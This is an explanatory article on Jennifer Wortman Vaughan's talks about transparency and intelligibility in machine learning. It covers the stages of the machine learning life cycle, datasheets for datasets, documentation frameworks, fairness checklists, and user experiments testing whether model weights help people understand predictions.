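# Jennifer Wortman Vaughan's Talks on Transparency Throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle

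## The talks and their central argument

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York, gave many versions of one talk on transparency in machine learning between 2019 and 2022. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, such as whether an email is spam or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In this field, transparency loosely means anything that lets people know how such a system was created, where it is used and why it behaves as it does. Wortman Vaughan argued that transparency has to help particular people reach particular goals, and that it is needed at every stage of a system's life, from the choice of a task to the feedback that arrives after release.

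Wortman Vaughan is a theorist by training and places her intellectual roots in machine learning theory and algorithmic economics, which uses the tools of computer science to study markets and incentives. Researchers in both fields start a paper with a simplified model that makes every assumption explicit, then prove what follows from it. In a 2020 podcast interview, Radical AI's *Designing for Intelligibility*, she traced her change of direction to a 2016 panel in Washington, where a speaker said that AI systems would soon be good enough to take all the uncertainty out of people's decisions. The remark horrified her because every prediction carries some uncertainty and every model rests on assumptions, and she suspected that people outside the field often saw neither. At the time, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton about an 80% chance of winning the presidential election, but the public was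 treating the result as settled.

Back in New York, she complained to her colleague Hanna Wallach, and the two began reading the new research on "interpretable" models. She recalled in a podcast from Microsoft Research (2025) that researchers were declaring models interpretable without saying to whom or for what purpose, and without testing them with people.

### From one keynote to seventeen talks

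Wortman Vaughan presented an early form of the argument to regulators on November 14, 2018, in a keynote at a hearing of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The official transcript, *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (FTC, 2018), shows that she spent most of her time on how bias gets into machine learning systems and turned to transparency toward the end. She later devoted an hour-long public webinar to transparency, which Microsoft (2020) dates to January 2020.

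The talk Wortman Vaughan repeated most often was "Intelligibility Throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle." Her curriculum vitae (Wortman Vaughan, 2024) lists 17 presentations of it, nine of them in the last three months of 2020.

| Date | Where she gave the talk |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Workshop on AI and human–computer interaction at the CHI conference |
| November 2019 | CSAIL–Microsoft Research workshop on trustworthy and robust AI |
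| October 2020 | IEEE VIS workshop on trust in visual analytics; Open Data Science Conference West; University of Bath; Boston University |
| November 2020 | Samsung AI Forum; University of Michigan; Max Planck Institute for Software Systems |
| December 2020 | Trustworthy ML Initiative; NeurIPS workshop on evaluation and training with humans in the loop |
| January 2021 | University of California, Santa Barbara |
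| April 2021 | Microsoft Data Science & Law Forum |
| September 2021 | UbiComp workshop on reviewable and auditable systems |
| November 2021 | AT&T Data Science Summit |
| March 2022 | Workshop on fairness and transparency in human–robot interaction |
| April 2022 | Rutgers workshop on democratizing AI |

The list covers selected talks, so there may have been more. It omits a November 2021 panel at a Federal Reserve conference on AI in consumer finance, which the CV records separately. Her slides for the panel, *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, are the most compact statement of the argument. Her talks since late 2022 have covered other subjects, including how far people should rely on generative AI.

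### Where people make the decisions

The slides begin with the way people often picture machine learning, in three words: data, model, predictions. The next slide replaces this with seven stages: task definition, dataset construction, model definition, training, testing, deployment and feedback. In the first picture, the data and predictions simply appear, and nobody seems to have decided anything. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, a 2021 book chapter by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, starts instead from the premise that people are at the heart of every stage. Wortman Vaughan described what those people decide most fully in her FTC keynote, where she went through the stages one at a time.

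Someone has to choose the task before there are any data. Wortman Vaughan's example was a group in China that tried in 2016 to predict from photographs of faces who would commit a crime. She said at the hearing that nobody should be attempting this with machine learning. A program that sorts faces into male and female is a subtler case, because defining the task that way ensures that the program will fail people who are neither.

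Building a dataset then means choosing a source, acquiring and cleaning the data, and perhaps labeling them. Amazon tried to build a recruiting tool, and a system trained on mostly male résumés and a history of hiring men will learn that pattern. Some US states were using essay-grading programs trained to treat human graders' scores as correct, including any biases in them.

A model is simpler than the world, so defining one means deciding what to leave out. One might assume, for instance, that the price of a house is a linear function of its bedrooms, bathrooms and square footage, plus random noise. The designers of a predictive policing system may assume that arrests measure crime, even where the police have long watched poorer neighborhoods more closely. Wortman Vaughan largely ruled out only one stage as a source of bias: training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to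 fit the data. She said that the algorithm itself probably adds no further bias, and that the belief that it does is a common misconception. The bias usually comes from the data, the model or the objective that people chose beforehand.

People have to choose what to measure when they test a system, and their choice can determine the result. COMPAS is a widely used tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica called it racially biased because its errors affected Black and white defendants differently. Northpointe, the company behind it, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a prediction of reoffending was about equally likely to be right for either group. Wortman Vaughan told the hearing that no system can have predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at the same time.

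She left out the condition that the groups must reoffend at different rates and the tool must make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that in both groups a tool misses 20% of those who will reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who will not. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right half the time. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, equal error rates or equally accurate flags, and anyone reading the test results needs to know what they decided.

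Once a system is deployed, the people who encounter it may differ from the people in its data. Wortman Vaughan cited 2011 research that found face recognition systems were substantially more accurate on faces from the region where they were developed. Feedback can then reinforce an early mistake. If a policing system sends more officers to neighborhoods with many arrests, those officers make more arrests there, and the system's next predictions for those neighborhoods rise.

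In 2018 she used the seven stages mostly to explain unfairness, but near the end she remarked that people could also look for intelligibility in different parts of the same pipeline. She imagined an employer who uses a system to match candidates to jobs and sees that its training data contains too few women. The employer would have learned something important about the system without learning anything about the model. She made this idea the subject of her later talks.

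### Traceability, communication and intelligibility

At the FTC she distinguished two things that people in policy circles mean by transparency: that people should be able to understand and monitor how AI systems work, and that those who deploy the systems should be honest about how and when they do so. In her later webinar, *Transparency and Intelligibility Throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, she divided transparency into three components, following the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group had presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) five months after her keynote. The definitions that follow are Wortman Vaughan's own, from the webinar.

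Traceability means documenting a system's goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions. Vaughan described it to Radical AI as being transparent with yourself and your own team. She also described it as the foundation for everything else, because people cannot be open about choices they never wrote down. Her example was the datasheet, a document that answers set questions about how and why someone made a dataset.

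Communication means being open about where machine learning is used and what its limits are. For this purpose, Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that describe the characteristics and limitations of some of its products.

Intelligibility means that stakeholders can understand and monitor a system's behavior as well as their goals require. A stakeholder here is anyone who builds, buys, uses or regulates the system, or is affected by its results.

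The three overlap. In 2018 she presented datasheets as a way to make data intelligible, and in 2020 as a form of traceability, adding that they could also serve as communication if end users could see them.

The expert group's word for intelligibility was "explainability." Wortman Vaughan finds that too limiting, since people can sometimes understand a system without receiving an explanation, as the employer who looked through the training data did. She also likes "intelligible" because it implies that the system is intelligible to someone. She and Wallach add that the term goes back to 2001 work in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In the 2021 slides, however, she uses "interpretability" throughout to mean the same thing.

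The distinction matters in practice because a company can publish a great deal without helping anyone understand its system. At the FTC, she called the release of a model's internals "literal transparency" and warned that it can work against intelligibility. Source code may show only that a program fits a linear model, and someone who lacks the training data and the learned weights can infer little from that about the model's behavior. Releasing the weights can also backfire. In an experiment she had run with colleagues, people who saw a model's internals were less likely to notice its mistakes, apparently because the information overwhelmed them. This could happen even with a model that had only two features.

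### Who needs to understand, and what for

If more information can leave people worse off, judging a disclosure requires knowing who will receive it and what they are trying to do. One of the 2021 slides shows a grid with CEOs, decision makers, lay people and regulators down the side and six goals across the top: auditing a single prediction, discovering new knowledge, making better decisions, debugging models, assessing bias and inspiring trust. Different approaches suit different combinations of audience and goal. She had made the same point earlier at the FTC with a set of questions to ask before choosing a method: why someone needs the explanation, who that person is, and whether it should cover one prediction or the whole system.

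Her standard example is a loan application. In the FTC version, an applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, while a data scientist wants to know why a model made an unexpected prediction. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that the applicant may be best served by a counterfactual explanation, which describes how her data would have to differ for the decision to change, but that this may be of little use to someone debugging the model.

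A hypothetical lender shows why. It subtracts twice an applicant's debts from her annual income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15 scores 10 and is turned down. She needs to know that she would qualify if she paid off $5,000 of debt or earned $10,000 more. If one branch has been entering monthly incomes instead of annual ones, the data scientist could read a hundred correct counterfactuals, each showing that a customer of that branch needs a much higher income, before suspecting a data entry error. A chart of incomes by branch would reveal the error immediately, but it wouldn't help the applicant learn how to get a loan.

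The chapter gives a real example of debugging, from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit them. One of their models was a set of rules that a person could read, including one that asthma lowered the risk. The rule fit the data because doctors sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed it would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers caught the error because the model was simple and they knew enough about asthma to find the rule odd.

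Her view of trust as a goal shifted somewhat. In 2018 she said that intelligibility could lead to greater trust, and gave the example of a teacher deciding whether to believe a prediction that a student will drop out. In the chapter, she and Wallach describe a system for evaluating teachers that reported a dramatic change in one teacher's quality within a year. Administrators could have trusted the system less if they had known that it relied only on students' test scores. This seems the better formulation, since an explanation should be able to lower confidence as well as raise it.

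### What she asked researchers to do

The 2021 slides end with three recommendations. First, researchers should stop relying on intuition about what makes a model understandable and test which of its features help users reach their goals. The main support for this is the experiment on information overload, in which people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Second, researchers should look beyond the model to the data, the objectives and the measures of performance. A customer deciding whether to buy a system may find a short account of what it can and cannot do more useful than detailed datasheets. Third, researchers should design and evaluate their methods in context, with the people who will use them. When Wortman Vaughan and her colleagues watched data scientists use two popular interpretability tools, they found that many trusted the tools too much.

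These points also appear in the abstract of Wortman Vaughan's Santa Barbara talk, *Intelligibility Throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021). The emphasis on testing was newer than the rest. She had closed the FTC keynote with five points to remember, including that no single solution fits every case and that nobody should treat transparency as an afterthought, but none of the five was about testing methods with users.

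The program requires a lot of work. The grid on her slide has 24 cells, and a method that works in one may fail in another, or in the same cell at a hospital instead of a bank. She and Wallach concede that user studies of this kind are extremely challenging. The studies require expertise in both machine learning and human–computer interaction, and they have to be realistic without taking up too much of the participants' time, which is hardest when the participants are doctors or data scientists. Nobody will run such a study for every system, so developers will have to rely on results from similar situations, and the talks offer little guidance on how similar those situations need to be.

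### Gaming, trade secrets and the law

The hosts of the 2020 podcast pressed Wortman Vaughan on the drawbacks of transparency. One pointed out that politicians study how Twitter picks its trending topics to get themselves onto the list. Wortman Vaughan agreed that full transparency can do harm, both by helping people game a system and by revealing a company's proprietary techniques. She suggested weighing the benefits and harms in each case and choosing a form of transparency that suits it. A company worried about its secrets might disclose the features its model uses, or the classes of features, but withhold the weights, the details of the model and the training data.

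That answer is reasonable on trade secrets but weaker on gaming. A list of features is close to what someone gaming the system would want, and a counterfactual explanation that helps a refused applicant is also an instruction for changing the outcome. Whether this is a problem depends largely on whether the change is real. A borrower who pays off $5,000 of debt has become a better risk, so the lender loses nothing by explaining how to qualify, but a politician who buys followers in order to trend has not become more popular. Disclosure is therefore least risky where a model relies on things that people can alter only by improving what the model is meant to measure. She did not draw this distinction in the interview.

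The legal objection applies more directly to her own position. If the right form of transparency depends on the stakeholder, the goal and the setting, it is hard to see what a law could require of everyone. When asked who should be accountable, she stressed that she was speaking for herself and not for Microsoft, and largely accepted this difficulty. She worried that regulators might impose overly strict rules, because no one solution fits every case. She thought standards could make sense in critical domains such as housing and loans, which governments already regulate heavily, but that the field would need a lot of flexibility elsewhere.

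Lending supports her argument. According to Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act both require US lenders to explain their credit decisions, and the financial industry has responded mainly by using models simple enough to serve as their own explanations. The problem of variation doesn't arise for such a law because it applies to a specific domain, stakeholder and kind of decision.

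The European Union has since imposed a broader duty through Article 50 of the AI Act, the subject of the European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026). The article's transparency requirements for providers and deployers of AI systems apply from August 2, 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, or emotion recognition.

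In Wortman Vaughan's terms, these are duties of communication. They require a company to disclose that AI is in use but not how it works, so they put few trade secrets at risk, and the same notice can serve a regulator and a teenager. One rule can therefore cover many industries, but it would do little for the refused loan applicant, who needs to know which of her debts to pay off. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to addressing her case. It entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved," but leaves open what counts as meaningful, which is the question Wortman Vaughan's talks were about. The chapter cites one proposal, by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that counterfactual explanations would be the most effective way to comply.

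## Recording decisions with datasheets and checklists

A lender can give a refused applicant meaningful information only if somebody there still knows how the company built its system. Wortman Vaughan told Radical AI that people tend to forget such things within a couple of months of making a dataset. Suppose an engineer deletes every past application that lists no salary. That removes most of the self-employed, and a year later nobody on the team can say why the model does so badly with them. Documenting such choices, the part of transparency called traceability, helps the team first. A note about the missing salaries would lead a colleague to the fault, and having to write it might have made the engineer reconsider.

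Her main example, the datasheet, comes from work she did with six other researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with even the simplest component. In theory, engineers can treat all capacitors as one idealized device, but real ones depart from the ideal in different ways, and a flaw that is harmless in one circuit can matter a great deal in another. Datasets vary similarly, but machine learning had no standard way to describe them.

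### Seven groups of questions

The two main readers of a datasheet are the people who create a dataset and the people who later use it to train or test a model. Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach the matching stage of the work. Gebru and colleagues tried out the questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs for research on face recognition.

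| Group | What creators record | Answers for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, who they are and who paid | To study whether two photos taken in uncontrolled conditions show the same person; the US National Science Foundation paid |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, known errors, which groups of people appear and whether anyone could identify them | 13,233 images of 5,749 people, with their names; 77.5% male and 83.5% White |
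| Collection | How they obtained the data, and with what consent and ethical review | Software gathered photos from online news; the people in them did not consent; ethical review unknown |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | A program found the faces and news captions supplied the names; the raw data still exist |
| Uses | Past uses, other possible uses and uses to avoid | Also suits face identification; unsuitable for high-stakes work such as law enforcement |
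| Distribution | Who receives the data, when, and under what legal terms | Public since October 2007, free and without a license; newspapers hold the copyright |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset and how corrections reach its users | The University of Massachusetts hosts it and announces changes on a mailing list |

The composition questions would have been the most useful to the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild. Anyone who reads them before gathering news photographs has to think about who appears in the news, and can still look for other sources. But Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet more than ten years after the dataset's release, from published sources. The demographic figures come from a later paper, for which paid crowd workers judged each person's age, gender and race. Gebru and colleagues had picked this dataset largely because its documentation was exemplary,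 yet no source recorded whether an ethics board had reviewed the project or whether anyone had analyzed its effects on the people in the photos.

A later user can learn from the datasheet that a good test score may hide high error rates for some groups. Suppose a system judges 99% of pairs correctly for White people and 85% for everyone else. On pairs with the dataset's racial proportions, it would score almost 97%, and the user would have no reason to suspect the 15% error rate. The user also learns that only 1,680 of the people have two or more photos, so all the matched pairs come from less than a third of the people, and that the program that found the faces missed most side views.

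Gebru and colleagues insist that the questions are not a checklist, so creators may drop those that do not apply and add others for their own field, such as one about the native language of the people who label a collection of texts. The researchers also oppose automating the answers, because the questions are meant to make creators reflect. In trials at two large US technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After advice from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for relevant facts, which an engineer can supply without making a legal judgment.

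None of this guarantees a good answer. The example datasheet lists the risk of harm from future uses as minimal because the photos were already public. That does not follow, since a public photo can help train a system that misidentifies a suspect, and the next answer is a warning against using the dataset in law enforcement. Readers also have to trust the creators' answers, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

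There is some evidence that datasheets help the people who use data. In a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, data scientists and engineers talked through a hypothetical project, and those who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. However, Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, so the benefit depends on whether ordinary dataset creators would write one as good.

### What practitioners did with the questions

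Wortman Vaughan and Wallach examined this with Heger, Marquis and one other colleague in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 14 people from four teams at one large international technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and a project manager. They then sent each person a 15-page Word document with 51 datasheet questions to answer about a recent dataset, and interviewed them again about the experience.

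The teams' existing records were scattered across wikis, slides, emails and code. Several participants considered the code the best documentation, since it shows exactly what happened to the data and never goes out of date. Code would show that the engineer deleted applications without salaries, but not why the engineer thought this was acceptable. One team had begun keeping its own short datasheets after finding a dataset it couldn't use because nobody had recorded its origins.

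Participants mostly liked the idea of documentation. They thought it would help newcomers, prevent repeated work and protect them from blame. But they focused on whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset and seldom considered whether they should. The researchers had to prompt them, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI. When asked which tasks their dataset should not be used for, five people answered that there were none.

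One participant, objecting to the questions about future uses, said they "cannot predict the future." Gebru and colleagues concede that dataset creators cannot foresee every misuse. But creators can often give a useful warning based on what they already know about the data. For example, if they know that fewer than 2% of the people in a set of photographs are 20 or younger, they have a reason to warn against using the set to recognize children.

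The form itself caused other difficulties. Datasheets were meant for data that rarely change, but 10 of the 14 participants chose streams that grow continuously, and some were unsure what counted as a dataset when theirs combined several others. Many did not explain terms that an outsider would not know. Most answered only the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed, so the attempt to discourage a bare "yes" or "no" had limited success. Incentives may explain this. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

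Heger and colleagues derived seven requirements for future documentation. They include concrete guidance on how features of a dataset can cause harm and what to do about it, explicit prompts for reflection, automatic adaptation to different kinds of data, and integration into the tools people already use. Participants wanted as much automation as possible, but the researchers did not simply adopt this because automation conflicts with the aim of making creators think. A reasonable compromise would be to let software fill in the number of records and the date of the last update, and have people answer the questions about consent and unsuitable uses.

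The study did not test datasheets fairly, as its authors acknowledge. They gave participants every question at once, without the advice on when to answer each one, whereas Gebru and colleagues expected teams to adapt the list and work on it during the project. The sample was also narrow, with fourteen people from one company. But documentation is a problem elsewhere too. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organizations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine learning systems. In an earlier survey that Heger and colleagues cite, about 60% of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third did not even label the columns.

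### The CLeAR framework

Wortman Vaughan returned to these difficulties in 2024 with twelve co-authors, several of whom had created competing forms of documentation. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) sets out four principles for choosing or designing a form, rather than offering a new one: documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Comparable documents share enough of a format for a reader to compare two datasets. Legible ones make sense to their intended audience, actionable ones help that audience make decisions, and robust ones stay up to date.

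Much of the framework's advice addresses problems that Heger and colleagues found. It recommends that creators who write only for themselves first decide on their audience, then either produce separate versions for different readers or put a plain summary above the technical details. For those who see documentation as unrewarded paperwork, it recommends building the task into existing tools and getting executives' support, since documentation without organizational backing "often falls by the wayside." It also tells teams to start documenting when they design the dataset, and Labeled Faces in the Wild illustrates the problems of starting later.

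The framework discusses the conflicts between these aims more openly than the original datasheet paper does. Dataset Nutrition Labels, modeled on food labels, use standard questions that make datasets easy to compare, but some of the questions don't apply to some datasets. IBM's FactSheets let people write their own questions, which suits individual cases but makes comparison harder. A full datasheet may work well for an expert but be far too long for anyone else. Openness can also conflict with privacy. The Sovereign Bodies Institute keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. Out of respect for the families, it publishes only a description of the data fields and reviews each request for more.

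Chmielinski and colleagues also say that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. A mandate could still avoid the rigid rules that Wortman Vaughan worried about in 2020 if the law required everyone to document a few basics and left the rest to each field. The framework suggests basics such as the intended use of every dataset, model or system, and the source and license of datasets. In medicine, developers of a tool that looks for cancer in scans would also have to report how many cases it misses, which matters less for a spam filter.

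A legal duty would give practitioners a reason to do the paperwork, though not necessarily to do it well. The framework lists as an open question how to persuade companies to disclose shortcomings that may expose them to lawsuits. Research at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, found that the most useful sections of a model's documentation, those on bias, risks and limitations, were also the hardest and slowest to write. The CLeAR principles are based on their authors' experience, and the paper does not test whether teams that follow them produce better documents.

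### The AI fairness checklist

Datasheets cover only the data, and many of the decisions that Wortman Vaughan described at the FTC come at other stages of the life cycle. The AI fairness checklist covers more of these stages. Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach developed it through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, as they report in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Its items fall under six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. At each one, a team looks for ways the system could harm particular groups, then revises its plans to prevent those harms or records why it cannot.

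That last step makes the checklist a form of traceability, but Wortman Vaughan did not present it as one. In the 2020 interview she brought it up while describing her research on fairness. Later she grouped it with datasheets as an answer to "process problems," which she thought more important than many of the technical problems that machine learning researchers prefer. Her slides for the Federal Reserve panel cite the datasheet paper and the study by Heger and colleagues to support looking beyond the model, but do not mention the checklist. The checklist belongs to a related line of her work and, like datasheets, makes people stop at a set point and put a decision into words.

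Madaio and colleagues warned that a checklist can reduce fairness, which depends on who uses a system and in what circumstances, to a list of technical tasks that a team can declare finished. They therefore wrote items to start discussions, and stated that completing them would not guarantee a fair system. Work on fairness often depended on individuals who raised concerns on their own initiative, and the practitioners also thought an official checklist could give those people some backing. This would work only in a company willing to delay a product because of problems raised in the discussion.

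Like a general datasheet, a general checklist needs adapting. In a 2024 follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how 13 practitioners at seven organizations adapted the checklist to their own products. This took considerable work and led to arguments about which values the system should serve, but it also helped teams develop a common language for fairness. The practitioners were less sure who should own the process and therefore be accountable for the result. Advising teams to adapt a checklist is sensible, but it gives them extra work that may be nobody's responsibility.

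### When a model writes the data

The original datasheet questions assume that data come from the world, through sensors, surveys or web pages. Developers now often use one AI model to write examples for training or testing another. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible AI experts. Practitioners used synthetic examples when real ones were scarce, and some said they could not evaluate generative systems at scale without synthetic data. They had trouble controlling the models' output and getting accurate portrayals of underrepresented groups. They checked the results mainly by reading them, which becomes impractical as datasets grow.

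A datasheet for synthetic data therefore needs to identify the model that produced it, the instructions the model received, and how people filtered and checked the output. The existing questions about collection can cover most of this. The questions about consent are harder to answer because, although no one supplied the new data directly, the model learned from text and images that people made. The dataset may also reproduce the model's gaps and stereotypes. To describe it properly, its creator needs documentation for the model's training data. According to Chmielinski and colleagues, most of the datasets behind large language models had poor documentation or none in 2024.

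*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already capture some of the information relevant to security and need only a few more questions.

It is unclear how many datasets now come with a datasheet, but recent evidence on models suggests that a common format is still a long way off. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model descriptions on Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A buyer comparing two models may have trouble finding the same information in both documents.

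Scoring datasheets is one way to push creators toward consistency. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard that awards 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. This would expose the one-line answers that Heger and colleagues received, and a regulator could apply it to many datasets quickly. But it would also bring back the box-ticking that Gebru and colleagues wanted to avoid. For example, Labeled Faces in the Wild would earn the full point for its purpose, but a user would have to read further to learn that more than three-quarters of the people in it are men.

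## Testing whether people understand models

A datasheet can show a lender's data scientist that the training data left out the self-employed, but not how the finished model weighs an applicant's debts against her income. Wortman Vaughan's talks compare two ways of making the model itself intelligible. Developers can build a glass-box model, which is simple enough for people to inspect directly, or build a complex model and add post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training to account for its predictions. She and her colleagues tested examples of both on people, and the results are her main reason for telling researchers not to trust their intuition.

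### Glass-box models

The simplest glass-box models are point systems that a decision maker can memorize. A generalized additive model, or GAM, can capture more complicated patterns. Wortman Vaughan's slides give its form as:

y = f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the prediction and each x is a feature, such as a patient's age. Each function f can have any shape but depends on a single feature, so a person can plot it and see what that feature adds to a prediction.

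The standard example in favor of models like this is the pneumonia project, whose researchers caught the false rule about asthma by reading it. A GAM trained on the same records would probably show the fault just as plainly, as a negative value for asthma that a doctor could object to and the developers could remove. The same pattern might go unnoticed in a neural network. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach add that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in medicine and criminal justice.

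However, the additive form can't capture how the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose that an apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet sells for $900,000. A second bathroom alone would raise the price to $1 million, and another 400 square feet alone would raise it to $1.1 million. Both together would raise it to $1.4 million, because buyers pay most for large apartments with enough bathrooms for a family. A GAM that got the first three prices right would add $100,000 and $200,000 to the base price and predict only $1.2 million for the apartment with both.

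### How SHAP divides a prediction

A more complex model could get all four prices right, but someone would then have to explain how much of the extra $500,000 is due to each feature. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, does this with a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. It averages what each feature contributes over every order in which the features could be added.

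| Order | Second bathroom adds | Extra space adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom first | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Space first | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The two averages add up to exactly $500,000. Real software usually starts from the model's average prediction instead of one typical apartment. The software also uses shortcuts, because eight features can be added in 40,320 orders.

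A reader can easily misunderstand the $200,000 credited to the bathroom. In the example, a second bathroom adds $100,000 to a small apartment and $300,000 to a large one, so no apartment gains $200,000 from it. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach say that most post-hoc techniques justify predictions rather than give their causes, and that some produce quite different explanations for similar cases.

### The apartment-price experiments

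Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues first circulated *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* in 2018 and published it in 2021. They argued that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly. They can only change something about a model, such as its number of features, and measure what people then do. The team measured how well people could guess a model's predictions, how closely they followed good predictions, and whether they corrected bad ones.

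For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. About a fifth worked alone and the rest had help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two-feature model estimated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

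Participants practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers picked apartments for which the two models' predictions matched after rounding, with one exception near the end. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

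People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse than people who saw no weights. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

This understanding did not lead to better decisions. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of $50,000 or more between those groups, so a smaller benefit is possible. Average errors in the final estimates differed by at most $16,000 across the four groups with a model. All four groups did better than people working without a model, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

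The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which led the model to overprice them. One had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. People without a model priced this apartment more accurately than people with one. The researchers made up the other, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to stray further from it.

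They then ran three more experiments, bringing the total to 3,800 participants. The last column below shows how much closer people who saw the weights stayed to the wrong price for the invented apartment than people who didn't. This is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers, estimated from the published test statistics. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small, and values around 0.5 medium.

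| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | About zero |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's predictions; half the people saw a warning about odd layouts | 0.37 without the warning, zero with it |

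The harm is real but small. In the first experiment, seeing the weights accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers about that apartment.

### Whether information overload was the cause

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment and priced it before they saw any weights, and the harm disappeared. But anchoring could also explain the harm. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights guessed high, as the model did, and may have anchored on that number. Those who saw a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

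The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but the harm remained, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain it. A red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms closed the gap between people who saw the weights and people who did not, as one would expect if the weights had distracted people.

It does not settle the matter, because the message also told people to take the layout into account in their predictions. That instruction could have helped even if the cause was something else. For example, people who read that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may have noticed all three bathrooms and found the price justified. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

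If overload were the main cause, eight weights should do more harm than two, but in the first two experiments the people who saw two weights stayed closest to the wrong price. Anchoring could explain this, since they were also the best at guessing the model's predictions. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so it cannot show whether eight weights would be worse without the guessing step. Wortman Vaughan told Radical AI that having fewer features also made people worse at catching mistakes, but the paper reports no strong effect of the number of features. Overload is a plausible explanation, but the paper says only that it "seemingly" caused the result.

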